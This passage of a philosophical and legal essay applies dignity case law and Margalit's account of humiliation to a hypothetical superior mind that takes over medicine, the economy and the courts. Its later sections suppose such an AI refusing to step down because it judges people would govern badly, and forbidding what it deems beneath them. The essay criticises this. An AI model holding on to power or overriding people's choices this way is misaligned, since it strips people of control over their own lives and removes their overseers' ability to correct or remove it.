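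Later judgments have been stricter with well-meaning officials. When police wanted to bug homes to solve serious crimes, the Federal Constitutional Court (2004) accepted that investigating a suspect does not in itself violate his dignity. But it barred surveillance of the core of private life, such as intimate talk between spouses, however grave the crime. It also held that the state may not watch someone so completely, and for so long, that it could build a profile of their personality. A mind that ran medicine and the economy might find it hard to avoid gathering enough information to build such a profile of everyone.

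### The hijacked plane

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre. About half an hour into the hijacking, they realised that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed once his demand was met. After this and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act. It let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if somebody was going to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it.

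Six people who often flew complained that the state might one day kill them under this law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the provision void because the federal government had no power to use military weapons in this way, and because shooting down a hijacked plane would violate the passengers' dignity. The passengers can't escape or influence what happens, and the hijackers already treat them as objects. The state would also treat them as objects if it shot the plane down, because it would kill them as a means of saving others and decide by itself whether they live.

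The court rejected three replies. The government's defenders said that the passengers would die in a few minutes anyway, but the court held that a life has the same protection however little of it is left. The second reply was that the passengers had become part of the weapon, and the court answered that this denied they were human beings. The third was that people who board a plane agree to the risk of being shot down, which the court called "an entirely preposterous fiction".

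The judges also stressed how little anyone on the ground can know about what is happening on board. A superior mind might be certain that the plane would hit a full stadium and that nobody on board could survive. But the court's main objection was to using the passengers' deaths to save other people, and that objection would still apply.

The court took a different view of a plane with only hijackers on board. The hijackers have chosen to attack and could stop at any time, so the state treats them as subjects when it holds them responsible and shoots them down. This reasoning bears on a caretaker that protects people from every consequence of what they do, because it makes answering for one's own choices part of being a subject.

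The court also held that nobody can lose their dignity, and that others can violate only the claim to respect that comes from it. Under German law, a bad caretaker would therefore violate a person's claim to respect but would not reduce their dignity.

### Three entertainments

The passengers never agreed to anything. In three other cases, everyone involved did.

In December 1981, Germany's Federal Administrative Court held that a businessman could not have a licence for a peep-show. Each customer sat alone in a booth and put a coin in a slot, which opened a window for a short time so that he could look at a naked woman on a revolving stage. The court thought ordinary striptease could be acceptable, because the dancer performs in front of an audience. In the peep-show, the woman could not see who was looking at her, and the customer bought the sight of her as he might buy something from a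 vending machine. The court accepted that she took part willingly, but held that dignity is an objective value and that an individual cannot waive respect for it.

In France, Manuel Wackenheim, who had dwarfism, earned money by putting on protective clothing and letting discotheque customers throw him a short distance onto an air bed. The mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned the show in 1991, but a lower court overturned the ban because the show threatened nobody's safety or peace. In October 1995 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, restored the ban. It ruled that mayors must protect public order, which includes respect for human dignity, and that using a disabled person as a projectile violated that dignity even though Wackenheim had agreed to it for pay.

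Wackenheim took France to the UN Human Rights Committee, arguing that there was little work in France for people with dwarfism and that dignity consisted in having a job. In *Wackenheim v. France*, decided in July 2002, the committee considered only whether the ban discriminated against him by applying only to people with dwarfism. It found the distinction reasonable because they were the only people anyone could throw. It also accepted that France needed the ban to protect public order, including dignity, but did not decide whose idea of dignity was better.

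The third case concerned the "Laserdrome" in Bonn, where players fired laser guns at sensors on each other's jackets. The city authorities banned the version with human targets in 1994. The operator, Omega, argued that the ban interfered with its right to use equipment and know-how from a British company, since the game was legal in Britain. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany could ban the game to protect human dignity even if other member states saw no problem with it. The German courts thought that playing at killing encourages an attitude that denies people's right to respect, but they had not found that the players degraded one another.

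### Whether dignity can bind its holder

In each of these cases, officials invoked dignity to stop adults from doing what they had agreed to do. The best reason for this is that one person's degradation can affect the standing of others. Customers who throw a man with dwarfism at a discotheque may be more willing to laugh at or pick up the next person with dwarfism they meet in the street. Wackenheim could consent to being thrown only for himself, not for other people with dwarfism. Similarly, an ambassador cannot waive her own diplomatic immunity, because it belongs to the state that sent her.

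A case that Bratiloveanu describes lends this some support. In 2004 the animal rights group PETA planned posters in Germany that showed photographs of concentration camp prisoners beside ones of farm animals. Three Jewish survivors who were not in the photographs objected. The Constitutional Court doubted that the posters violated anyone's dignity, but it let a ban stand. It accepted that Jews living in Germany saw themselves as members of a group marked by its fate, to whom everyone else owed a special moral obligation, and that this self-understanding was part of their dignity. So the treatment of some members of a group can affect the standing of others. But the case depended on German history, since Austria's supreme court allowed the same posters.

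But the bans turn dignity from a claim people can make into a duty others impose on them. Wackenheim lost his job in the name of his own dignity, and nobody had to find him another. The object formula can even be used against the people who rely on it, because a state that takes away a man's living to improve how the public thinks of people like him comes close to using him as a means.

It is also unclear where such reasoning would stop. Boxers agree to be hit in the face for money, which looks at least as bad as being thrown onto an air bed. In *Grosse Wuerde kleine Muenze* (FAZ, 2001), the German jurist Horst Dreier described how lawyers had begun to invoke dignity in everyday disputes, and he did not think the object formula prevented this.

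The argument from other people's standing seems the stronger of the two, but it doesn't quite support what the courts said. If Wackenheim's act made life worse for other people with dwarfism, they had a complaint, and the state could protect them as it protects anyone from harm. The state would need evidence of that harm, which the Conseil d'État did not offer. This argument also doesn't depend on the idea that a man's own dignity can be grounds for forbidding him to do something that leaves nobody else worse off.

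### A right to end one's own life

The Federal Constitutional Court came close to rejecting that idea in February 2020, when it struck down a 2015 law that made it a crime to offer help with suicide on a regular basis. Seriously ill people, doctors and associations that provided such help had challenged the law. The court held that the right of personality, which rests partly on dignity, includes a right to a self-determined death and the freedom to accept help from anyone willing to give it. This right does not depend on illness, and the state may not judge whether a person's reasons are good enough, but nobody has a duty to help.

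The court held that deciding to die can express dignity, even though it is the last thing a person does. This rejects an argument the government could have made, that people who end their lives destroy the basis of their own dignity. The object formula is based on a rule of Kant's, and the court kept his idea that people are subjects, but it did not adopt his view of what they owe themselves. Kant condemned suicide as using oneself merely as a means.

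It is hard to see why a woman may choose to die but not to work in a peep-show. Arguably, the peep-show customer treats her as an object, whereas nobody need do so when she dies. But the rulings also differ on consent, since the judges of 1981 saw that she was willing and gave her decision no weight, while the judges of 2020 treated a person's own decision as what dignity protects. The later view is more convincing. The state still has a role under it, because the 2020 court allowed parliament to require advice and waiting periods, so that people make a free and informed decision without pressure.

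### How rank and worth explain the cases

Dignity as inner worth best explains the court's ruling on the hijacked plane. The court refused to add up lives, even though the people on the ground could far outnumber those on the plane. This fits Bader's reading of Kant, in which dignity is a status and not a value that can be added up.

Rank explains the judgment less easily. Waldron observes that some philosophers' definitions of dignity, such as that of the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, seem unrelated to nobility or an upright bearing. One could say the same of the court's reasoning, since a passenger's claim not to be shot down has nothing to do with how she carries herself. A defender of the rank account could say that no lord would let a minister put him to death without a hearing, and that everyone now has the same protection. This explains why the state may not dispose of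 the passengers at will, but not why their number makes no difference, since everyone on the ground has the same rank.

In the cases of the thrown man and the peep-show, though, rank explains more than worth does. Nobles had to behave as their rank required, and a duke who let drinkers throw him across a room would have embarrassed every other duke. If all human beings share one high rank, it makes some sense that they share an interest in how each of them behaves. Being thrown did not change Wackenheim's inner worth, so anyone who objects on the basis of worth has to say that the customers failed to respect it, and he denied that they had.

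Neither account gives much support to the ban in Omega. Every player was both a shooter and a target, so nobody ranked lower than anyone else, and they all went home unhurt. The ban looks more like a judgement about which games are good for people.

An account that bases worth on the ability to direct one's own life supports the court on assisted suicide, while Kant's own account counts against it. A rank account could support either side, because noblemen claimed to be masters of their own affairs but also had duties that came with their rank.

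### Decisions made by machines

The existing law closest to the caretaker case is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone, if these have legal or similarly serious effects. The article doesn't mention dignity, but the worry is close to Dürig's, since people sorted by a program's scores may never get to speak for themselves.

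There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a statute authorises, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. Someone who agrees to such a decision or enters into such a contract still has the right to bring in a human being, put her own point of view and contest the result. So consent matters here, unlike in the peep-show case, but it doesn't remove every safeguard. For decisions under a statute, the article requires only "suitable measures", and a government run by a superior mind would use this exception. French data protection law goes further for courts, barring any judgment that assesses a person's behaviour from resting on automated processing meant to evaluate their personality.

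The EU's Court of Justice has read these rights broadly. In 2023 it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it. In February 2025 it ruled on the case of a woman in Austria who could not get a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month because a program had rated her a bad credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the program had used her data, and that giving her a complicated formula was not enough.

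This trend may not continue. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that companies may use the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also provides for explanations of certain important decisions, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

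Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, doubted that rights to complain afterwards are enough. People often can't tell that a system has treated them badly, let alone prove it, because the systems are opaque and personalised treatment leaves them nobody to compare themselves with. A mistake in one system can also affect everyone it assesses. Orwat and colleagues would rather prevent harm, but that requires clear criteria, and rules that judges apply case by case are hard to turn into general standards. This is a particular problem for the object formula, since the Constitutional Court insists on judging each situation separately.

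All these rules assume that a human reviewer can improve on the machine's decision. If a machine caretaker judges better than any reviewer, a review will seldom make the decision more accurate. But a review could still let a person speak to someone who must answer her and whom other people can replace.

### A vote for the caretaker

Suppose a country holds a fair referendum and 80% vote to permanently hand over medicine, the economy and the courts to a superior mind. Their reasons are good, because many of them have relatives it could cure.

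The other 20% have not agreed to anything. A majority can bind a minority in ordinary politics partly because the minority may win a later vote, and this vote removes that chance. The majority also cannot say that everyone agreed by living in the country. The judges who rejected the claim that passengers who board a plane consent to its being shot down would hardly accept that argument. Children and people born later would not have voted at all.

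Even if the vote were unanimous, the judges of 1981 could object that nobody can waive respect for dignity. The judgment of 2020 gives the voters a better case. If a person may choose to die, it seems odd that she may not choose to let something wiser run the hospitals. But someone who dies cannot later want to reverse the choice, whereas the voters will live under the caretaker for decades, and some will change their minds. Respect for self-determination is a good reason to let people hand over decisions, but it hardly justifies stopping them from ever taking those decisions back.

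In its 2020 ruling, the court wanted people to decide without undue pressure. Voters who had got most of their information from the mind, when the mind was also the candidate, would not clearly meet that standard.

In Germany the vote would probably be unlawful. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law forbids even constitutional amendments that affect human dignity or the basic principles of the state, which include democracy. Two judges who dissented from the Federal Constitutional Court's 2004 decision wrote that this article should stop the first steps towards dismantling such guarantees. The last article of the Basic Law does let the German people adopt a new constitution, but lawyers disagree about whether the people could use it to abandon democracy.

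Someone would have to enforce the objection, and they could do so only if they acted in time. The frequent flyers won their case before the air force had shot down any plane, because the Federal Constitutional Court thought it unreasonable to make them wait until they were victims. Opponents of the caretaker would likewise need to go to court before it took over, because afterwards they would be asking the caretaker to rule against itself.

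But human judges who blocked the handover would be claiming to know better than 80% of the voters, or all of them, what the voters' dignity required. The judges could answer that they were only keeping the choice open and that the voters could still use the mind's advice. The mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge could not have said that to Wackenheim. The caretaker could not say it either if it took over the power to decide what dignity requires and began, with the best intentions, to forbid whatever it thought beneath us.

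## Whether care by a superior mind must humiliate

A caretaker that forbade whatever it thought beneath us would treat adults as immature. Avishai Margalit considers such paternalism especially humiliating. His 1996 book *The Decent Society* examines how institutions humiliate the people in their power, which they can do even while keeping them safe and well fed.

### What a decent society avoids

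Margalit calls a society decent if its institutions do not humiliate people, and civilized if its members do not humiliate one another. In *Politik der Würde*, the German edition of his book, Margalit (1996) says that communist Czechoslovakia could be described as civilized but not very decent. People under the caretaker might be as kind to each other as ever, and so have a civilized society, but whether it was also decent would depend on how the caretaker treated them.

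He asks institutions to avoid humiliating people rather than to show them respect, partly because removing a painful evil is more urgent than providing a good. He also thinks respect may be mostly a by-product of what people do for other reasons, so aiming at it directly might not work, just as someone who decides to be spontaneous can only pretend. His test therefore suits a superior mind, which could easily learn every polite phrase. Its manners would be weak evidence of respect, but we could still check whether it did the things that humiliate people.

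By Margalit's definition, people are humiliated when they have sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. In *Upokorzenie*, a Polish translation of the book's first chapter, Margalit (2020) compares this with fear. There is sound reason to fear a tiger on the loose and normally none to fear a fly, whatever anyone actually feels. Similarly, people can have sound reason to feel humiliated without feeling that way, or feel humiliated without sound reason.

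Margalit describes humiliation in three ways, which the sociologist Steven Lukes (1997) quotes in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*. One is treating people as if they were not human, for example as beasts or machines. Another is doing things that show or cause a loss of basic control. The third is rejecting someone from the "Family of Man". Margalit thinks these are closely linked, because the victim experiences the humiliator's rejection as a loss of control. Lukes disagrees, because a person can be rejected without losing control of anything. He also points out, and Margalit accepts, that it is sometimes right to treat people rather like machines, as surgeons do in an operating theatre.

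Lukes seems right that any of the three can occur without the others, and the caretaker case is an example. The caretaker doesn't treat people as beasts, since it talks to them and lets them answer. People have clearly lost some basic control, though not all of it. Exclusion is harder to judge. In *Human Dignity between Kitsch and Deification*, Margalit (2007) describes respect for human beings as horizontal, owed by members of one family to each other, while social honour can also be vertical. A mind outside the family can exclude all its members from governing, though it can't very well expel anyone from the family itself.

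### Weather, an official or an institution

Margalit says that only human beings can humiliate. In his view, Richard III, who was so misshapen that even dogs growled at him, had every reason to lament his fate but no sound reason to feel humiliated, as long as his body was the work of nature. A superior mind is neither a human being nor a force of nature, so it isn't obvious what Margalit should say about it.

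If the caretaker is like the weather, nothing it does can humiliate anyone. A woman it moved out of her house would be unlucky rather than humiliated, as if a flood had driven her out. But Margalit adds that living conditions can humiliate when they result from what people did or failed to do. People built the caretaker, so its rule would be more like a flood caused by engineers neglecting a dam. The woman could blame the caretaker's builders, but someone born a century later could blame only people who had already died.

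The comparison with weather is weak anyway, because weather can't communicate. In *Indecent Compromise* (2006), Margalit distinguishes coercion from compulsion because coercion depends on communicating a threat. A landslide can compel drivers to turn back, but a policeman who threatens to arrest them is coercing them. The caretaker can also coerce people by threatening them. In *Decent equality and freedom* (1997), a postscript to the book, Margalit says that the humiliation in coercion and inequality depends partly on what they communicate and symbolise.

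If the caretaker is like an official, it can humiliate people even if it means well. Margalit sets aside the intentions of clerks, police officers and social workers when he asks whether their conduct degrades people. People could also complain directly to the caretaker and, unlike a flood, it could apologise.

Margalit's claim that only humans can humiliate would cover an official but exclude the caretaker. His reasons don't support that exclusion. He discusses people who feel humiliated by old age or ugliness, and suggests that they may be assuming that God is behind nature and is humiliating them. He takes nature to be neutral, so he considers this a secondary, metaphorical sense of the word. He and they disagree about whether *somebody* is responsible for a person's condition, and a superior mind that decides how to treat people is somebody in the relevant sense. His claim seems to apply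 only to a world in which nobody but humans could be responsible.

Other accounts give human beings a larger part in humiliation. Berkovski (2017), in *A Naturalist View of Humiliation*, starts from public encounters with other people, and Laing (2023) is attracted to the idea that a young singer's humiliation consists in how she appears to her audience. If so, it matters who is watching. A caretaker that read out a man's failings to his neighbours would humiliate him in front of a human audience. If it just noted them in a file, it could humiliate him only by being an audience itself, able to see him *as* ridiculous or pathetic. Unlike a camera, a mind that understood people well could presumably see him that way.

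The comparison with an institution avoids this difficulty. A benefits office can humiliate people through its rules even if every clerk is courteous, and it would still do so if software replaced the clerks. The caretaker could therefore humiliate people even if it had no inner life. The people who built it and anyone who helps keep it running would share the responsibility. The normal remedy is to change the rules, but people under the caretaker can only ask for that.

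The caretaker runs the hospitals and courts, so it is at least an institution, which is enough for Margalit's test to apply. If it really understands and judges people, it is also like an official.

### How help can humiliate

Margalit devotes chapters to bureaucracy and welfare, where officials may humiliate the people they help. He thinks poverty itself humiliates, since the poor lose control over their lives and look like failures, even to themselves. But a society that relieves poverty through charity humiliates the poor too, because it acts out of pity and expects gratitude. He prefers a welfare state, in which people are entitled to help. Its officials may be rude, but he doesn't think they have to be.

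A superior mind could deliver help in a less humiliating way than any existing welfare office, because it would never be rude or tired and could arrange the help discreetly. *Rattling the Cage*, an opinion column in The Jerusalem Post, observes that a government bank transfer shames nobody in public, whereas acquaintances can see who is queuing for a charity's Passover food baskets.

Courtesy and discretion don't solve everything. The New York Review of Books, reviewing the sociologist Richard Sennett's *Respect*, describes Cabrini Green, the Chicago housing project where Sennett lived as a child after the Second World War. Benign officials had planned it so that black and white residents could live together peacefully, and the apartments were much better than the shacks many black families had left in the rural South. But the residents had no say in the design, and the officials who made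 the decisions didn't come to their meetings. When schoolchildren fought, the police heard about it first, then the social workers and teachers, and the parents last.

The same review shows that bossiness doesn't always humiliate. Mother Frances Cabrini, an Italian nun who worked with poor immigrants in Chicago, freely told them to straighten up and become good Americans, and they loved her for it. She thought they were her equals before God. They may still have had sound reason to object, but it would be odd to say she didn't respect them. The officials of Cabrini Green may well have been more polite, but they treated the residents as spectators of what was done for them.

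Suppose a seventy-year-old man with severe arthritis asks the caretaker for help at home. If it refused without explanation, it would be treating him like an object. It should give a reason that he can understand and challenge, for instance by pointing out that the caretaker has overlooked the stairs. If he still disagrees, he needs a way to appeal, preferably to people who can change the decision.

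The caretaker would also have to decide whether to believe him. *Trust in the decent society*, from the Institute for Human Sciences (IWM) in Vienna, argues that a society is more decent if it trusts people's word, and that distrust humiliates them. Officials now have to rely on what claimants tell them because checking is expensive. The caretaker might already know how far the man walked on every day last year. If it never needed to ask him, his word would make no difference, even if it never accused him of lying. It could instead ask him and normally accept his answer, though this would let through a few mistakes and some cheating.

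Privacy raises a similar problem, because sensors in the bathroom might save his life if he fell but would also intrude on him. Visitors from an English charity that trained the social reformer Jane Addams entered a client's house only when invited, and the caretaker could likewise use sensors only with his permission. He should also be able to refuse some of the help and keep the rest. If he had to accept the sensors to get his meals, his consent would mean very little.

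Giving people a real share in decisions is harder, because a superior mind could predict what everyone would say at a meeting and decide beforehand. One contributor to the special issue of *Social Research* that Mack (1997) edited on *The Decent Society* says that depriving people of honour means denying them a voice or refusing them an ear. The caretaker could let everyone speak and still refuse to listen. A good test is whether the outcome ever differs from what the caretaker would have chosen alone. Suppose the man and his neighbours vote to spend money on a garden rather than a safer lift. They have a share in decisions if they get the garden, but not if they get the lift and a thoughtful letter.

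It also matters whether people can regard the help as theirs. According to the New York Review of Books, retirement pensions and Medicare, the American health programme for older people, are the best-supported parts of the welfare state because people feel they have already paid for them. People under the caretaker or their ancestors built it, although they will not have paid for it in taxes. They could reasonably regard its services as a return on that work, which would make gratitude less appropriate.

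Lukes adds *ascriptive* humiliation, which means mistreating people because of what they are, not what they do. The man might suffer this even if he got everything he asked for. Lukes's example is the Europeans' club in George Orwell's novel *Burmese Days*, which keeps out anyone who isn't white. If the man had been a judge, and the caretaker had dismissed all human judges without looking at anyone's record, his position would be similar to that of the people the club excludes. The comparison would be weaker if the caretaker had examined his judgments and found them poor. But a rule that no human may ever hold an office, whatever their abilities, resembles the club's rule.

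### Total control and the ban on degrading treatment

Waldron considers the suggestion that the ban on degrading treatment in human rights treaties protects people from a specific evil, gross humiliation in places such as prisons and hospitals, where others have almost total control over how they live. He doesn't think this makes a general account of dignity unnecessary. But he reads the ban as protecting people's self-possession in custody, and he thinks treating detainees like infants conflicts with this.

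In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights decided such a case. The Bulgarian authorities had put Rusi Stanev, a man with schizophrenia, under partial guardianship and placed him in a remote home for men with mental disorders. The food was poor and the heating inadequate. The staff did not return washed clothes to the same men, which the court thought likely to make the residents feel inferior. The government blamed a lack of money. The court found the conditions degrading even though nobody had meant to humiliate Stanev, which agrees with Margalit's view that humiliation does not require intent.

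A superior mind would easily manage the heating and the laundry. But Stanev also complained that he could not go to court himself to ask for his legal capacity back. The court held that this violated his right to a fair hearing, but did not treat it as part of the degrading treatment. So in that case the court considered how people with total control behaved separately from whether their control could ever end. A well-run caretaker would treat people decently but still leave them, like Stanev, unable to seek an end to its control themselves.

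### Whether people have to feel humiliated

The philosopher Daniel Statman thinks accounts like Margalit's are too detached from psychology. In *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect* (2000), he describes humiliation as an actual threat to a person's self-respect, or an actual fall in it. We can recognise this without first deciding whether all human beings have a special dignity. *Self-respect* (2020), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the underlying disagreement. On a subjective view, people have self-respect as long as they value themselves by their own standards, while on an objective view some attitudes and actions show self-respect and others don't, whatever the person thinks.

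The two accounts of humiliation differ about a case Sennett describes. A young man from Cabrini Green who had become a surgeon went back to his school to encourage the pupils. They had listened quietly to clerks and typists, but they jeered at him. Sennett suggests that they heard him asking why they couldn't do what he had done. If their self-respect fell, he humiliated them in Statman's sense, although he meant to help and did nothing wrong. On Margalit's account, they had no sound reason to feel humiliated. A superior mind could lower people's self-respect in the same way, merely by being good at things.

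The two accounts also disagree about people born under the caretaker. A young woman who thinks well of herself and has never wanted to vote is not humiliated on Statman's account. Margalit could say that she has sound reason to feel humiliated, even if she never does.

Statman's account has the advantage that we could find out whether she was humiliated by asking her. Margalit has to say which reasons are sound, and Lukes complains that Margalit doesn't explain how to decide when people disagree, especially about symbols. Margalit offers only a presumption in favour of how vulnerable minorities interpret a gesture. People under the caretaker would be vulnerable, though not a minority. If the presumption extends to them, the caretaker should start by believing them when they say something is humiliating, even if it is sure they have misunderstood.

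But if humiliation is only a matter of feeling, the caretaker could abolish it with a drug that kept everyone's self-respect high. Statman could answer that drugging people would be wrong for some other reason, and he may well be right about how psychologists should use the word "humiliation". But his account still can't explain what is wrong with an arrangement that leaves people feeling fine. To explain that, we need to know whether they have good grounds for complaint, which Margalit was trying to describe.

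The European Court of Human Rights uses both ideas. It holds that treatment can be degrading if it shows a lack of respect for someone's dignity, or if it arouses feelings of fear or inferiority strong enough to break their resistance. In 2015 it ruled against Belgium because police officers in Brussels had slapped two brothers in the face, once each. The court said that treatment may be degrading if victims are humiliated in their own eyes, whatever anyone else thinks.

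### Being unable to end it

A pessimist could grant that the caretaker gives reasons, hears appeals and respects people's privacy, but object that it does so only because it chooses to. On this view the arrangement itself is humiliating, because people can't end the caretaker's rule, however tactfully it treats them.

Margalit discusses an anarchist who goes further and says that being at the mercy of any power is humiliating, even if that power never uses force. Margalit replies that human beings need society, and that a lasting society probably needs institutions with power over people. If those institutions humiliated people merely by existing, people would be humiliated by being human, which makes no more sense than feeling humiliated by having a digestive system.

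This is a fair reply to the anarchist, but it doesn't help the caretaker. People need hospitals and courts, but they had both before the caretaker took over, and they could remove the governments that ran them. Margalit says that institutions people could do without have some potential to humiliate. Waiting until people forgot how to run hospitals wouldn't help the caretaker either, because its own rule would have created their need for it.

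The law on life imprisonment gives the pessimist some support. In 2013, in a case brought by three British murderers serving whole-life sentences, the European Court of Human Rights held that a life sentence violates the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment if the prisoner has no prospect of release and no possibility of review. So permanence can make a sentence unlawful even if the prison is decent. People under the caretaker are much freer than these prisoners, but they also haven't done anything to deserve a life sentence.

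The pessimist's argument is too broad, though, if it condemns all dependence that people can't end. Schweiger argues in *Poverty and Critique in the Modern Working Society* that poverty humiliates because being poor means being unable to take care of oneself. Yet a man with type 1 diabetes, who will depend on others to make his insulin for the rest of his life, has no sound reason to consider his self-respect injured. Nor does a paralysed woman who needs somebody to lift her out of bed every morning, as long as the helper comes when she asks and does it the way she wants. Many people in her position don't find such help humiliating, and it would be insulting to tell them they should.

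But nobody is *keeping* these people dependent. Suppose a treatment would let the woman walk again, and her helper hid it from her because he thought she would be safer in bed. Even if he were as gentle as ever, she would have good reason to feel humiliated when she found out. He would have decided that she was unfit to run her own life, and all his later care would depend on that decision.

The same distinction applies to the caretaker. If it could let people remove it but refuses because it thinks they would govern themselves badly, it humiliates them, and the pessimist is right that no manner of care would make up for that. If its builders made it impossible to remove, and it has looked for a safe way to change this and found none, people are more like the woman before there was a treatment. They would have much less of a complaint against the caretaker than against its builders. The caretaker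 would have to keep looking and tell them honestly what it found.

The hardest case is a caretaker that could step down but expects millions of people to die if it does, including children who had no say. It would then be protecting some people from a decision that others made, which is different from treating everyone as a child. But people who deny competent adults their freedom have usually said that freedom would end in disaster, so the caretaker's word would not be enough. The European court did not order the three murderers' release, but it required a review at which they could argue, with a real chance of success, that there was no longer good reason to hold them. If people could likewise argue against the caretaker's control before judges who did not work for it, and it would step down if it lost, they could accept its care in the meantime without much humiliation, though they would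 then have a way to remove it.
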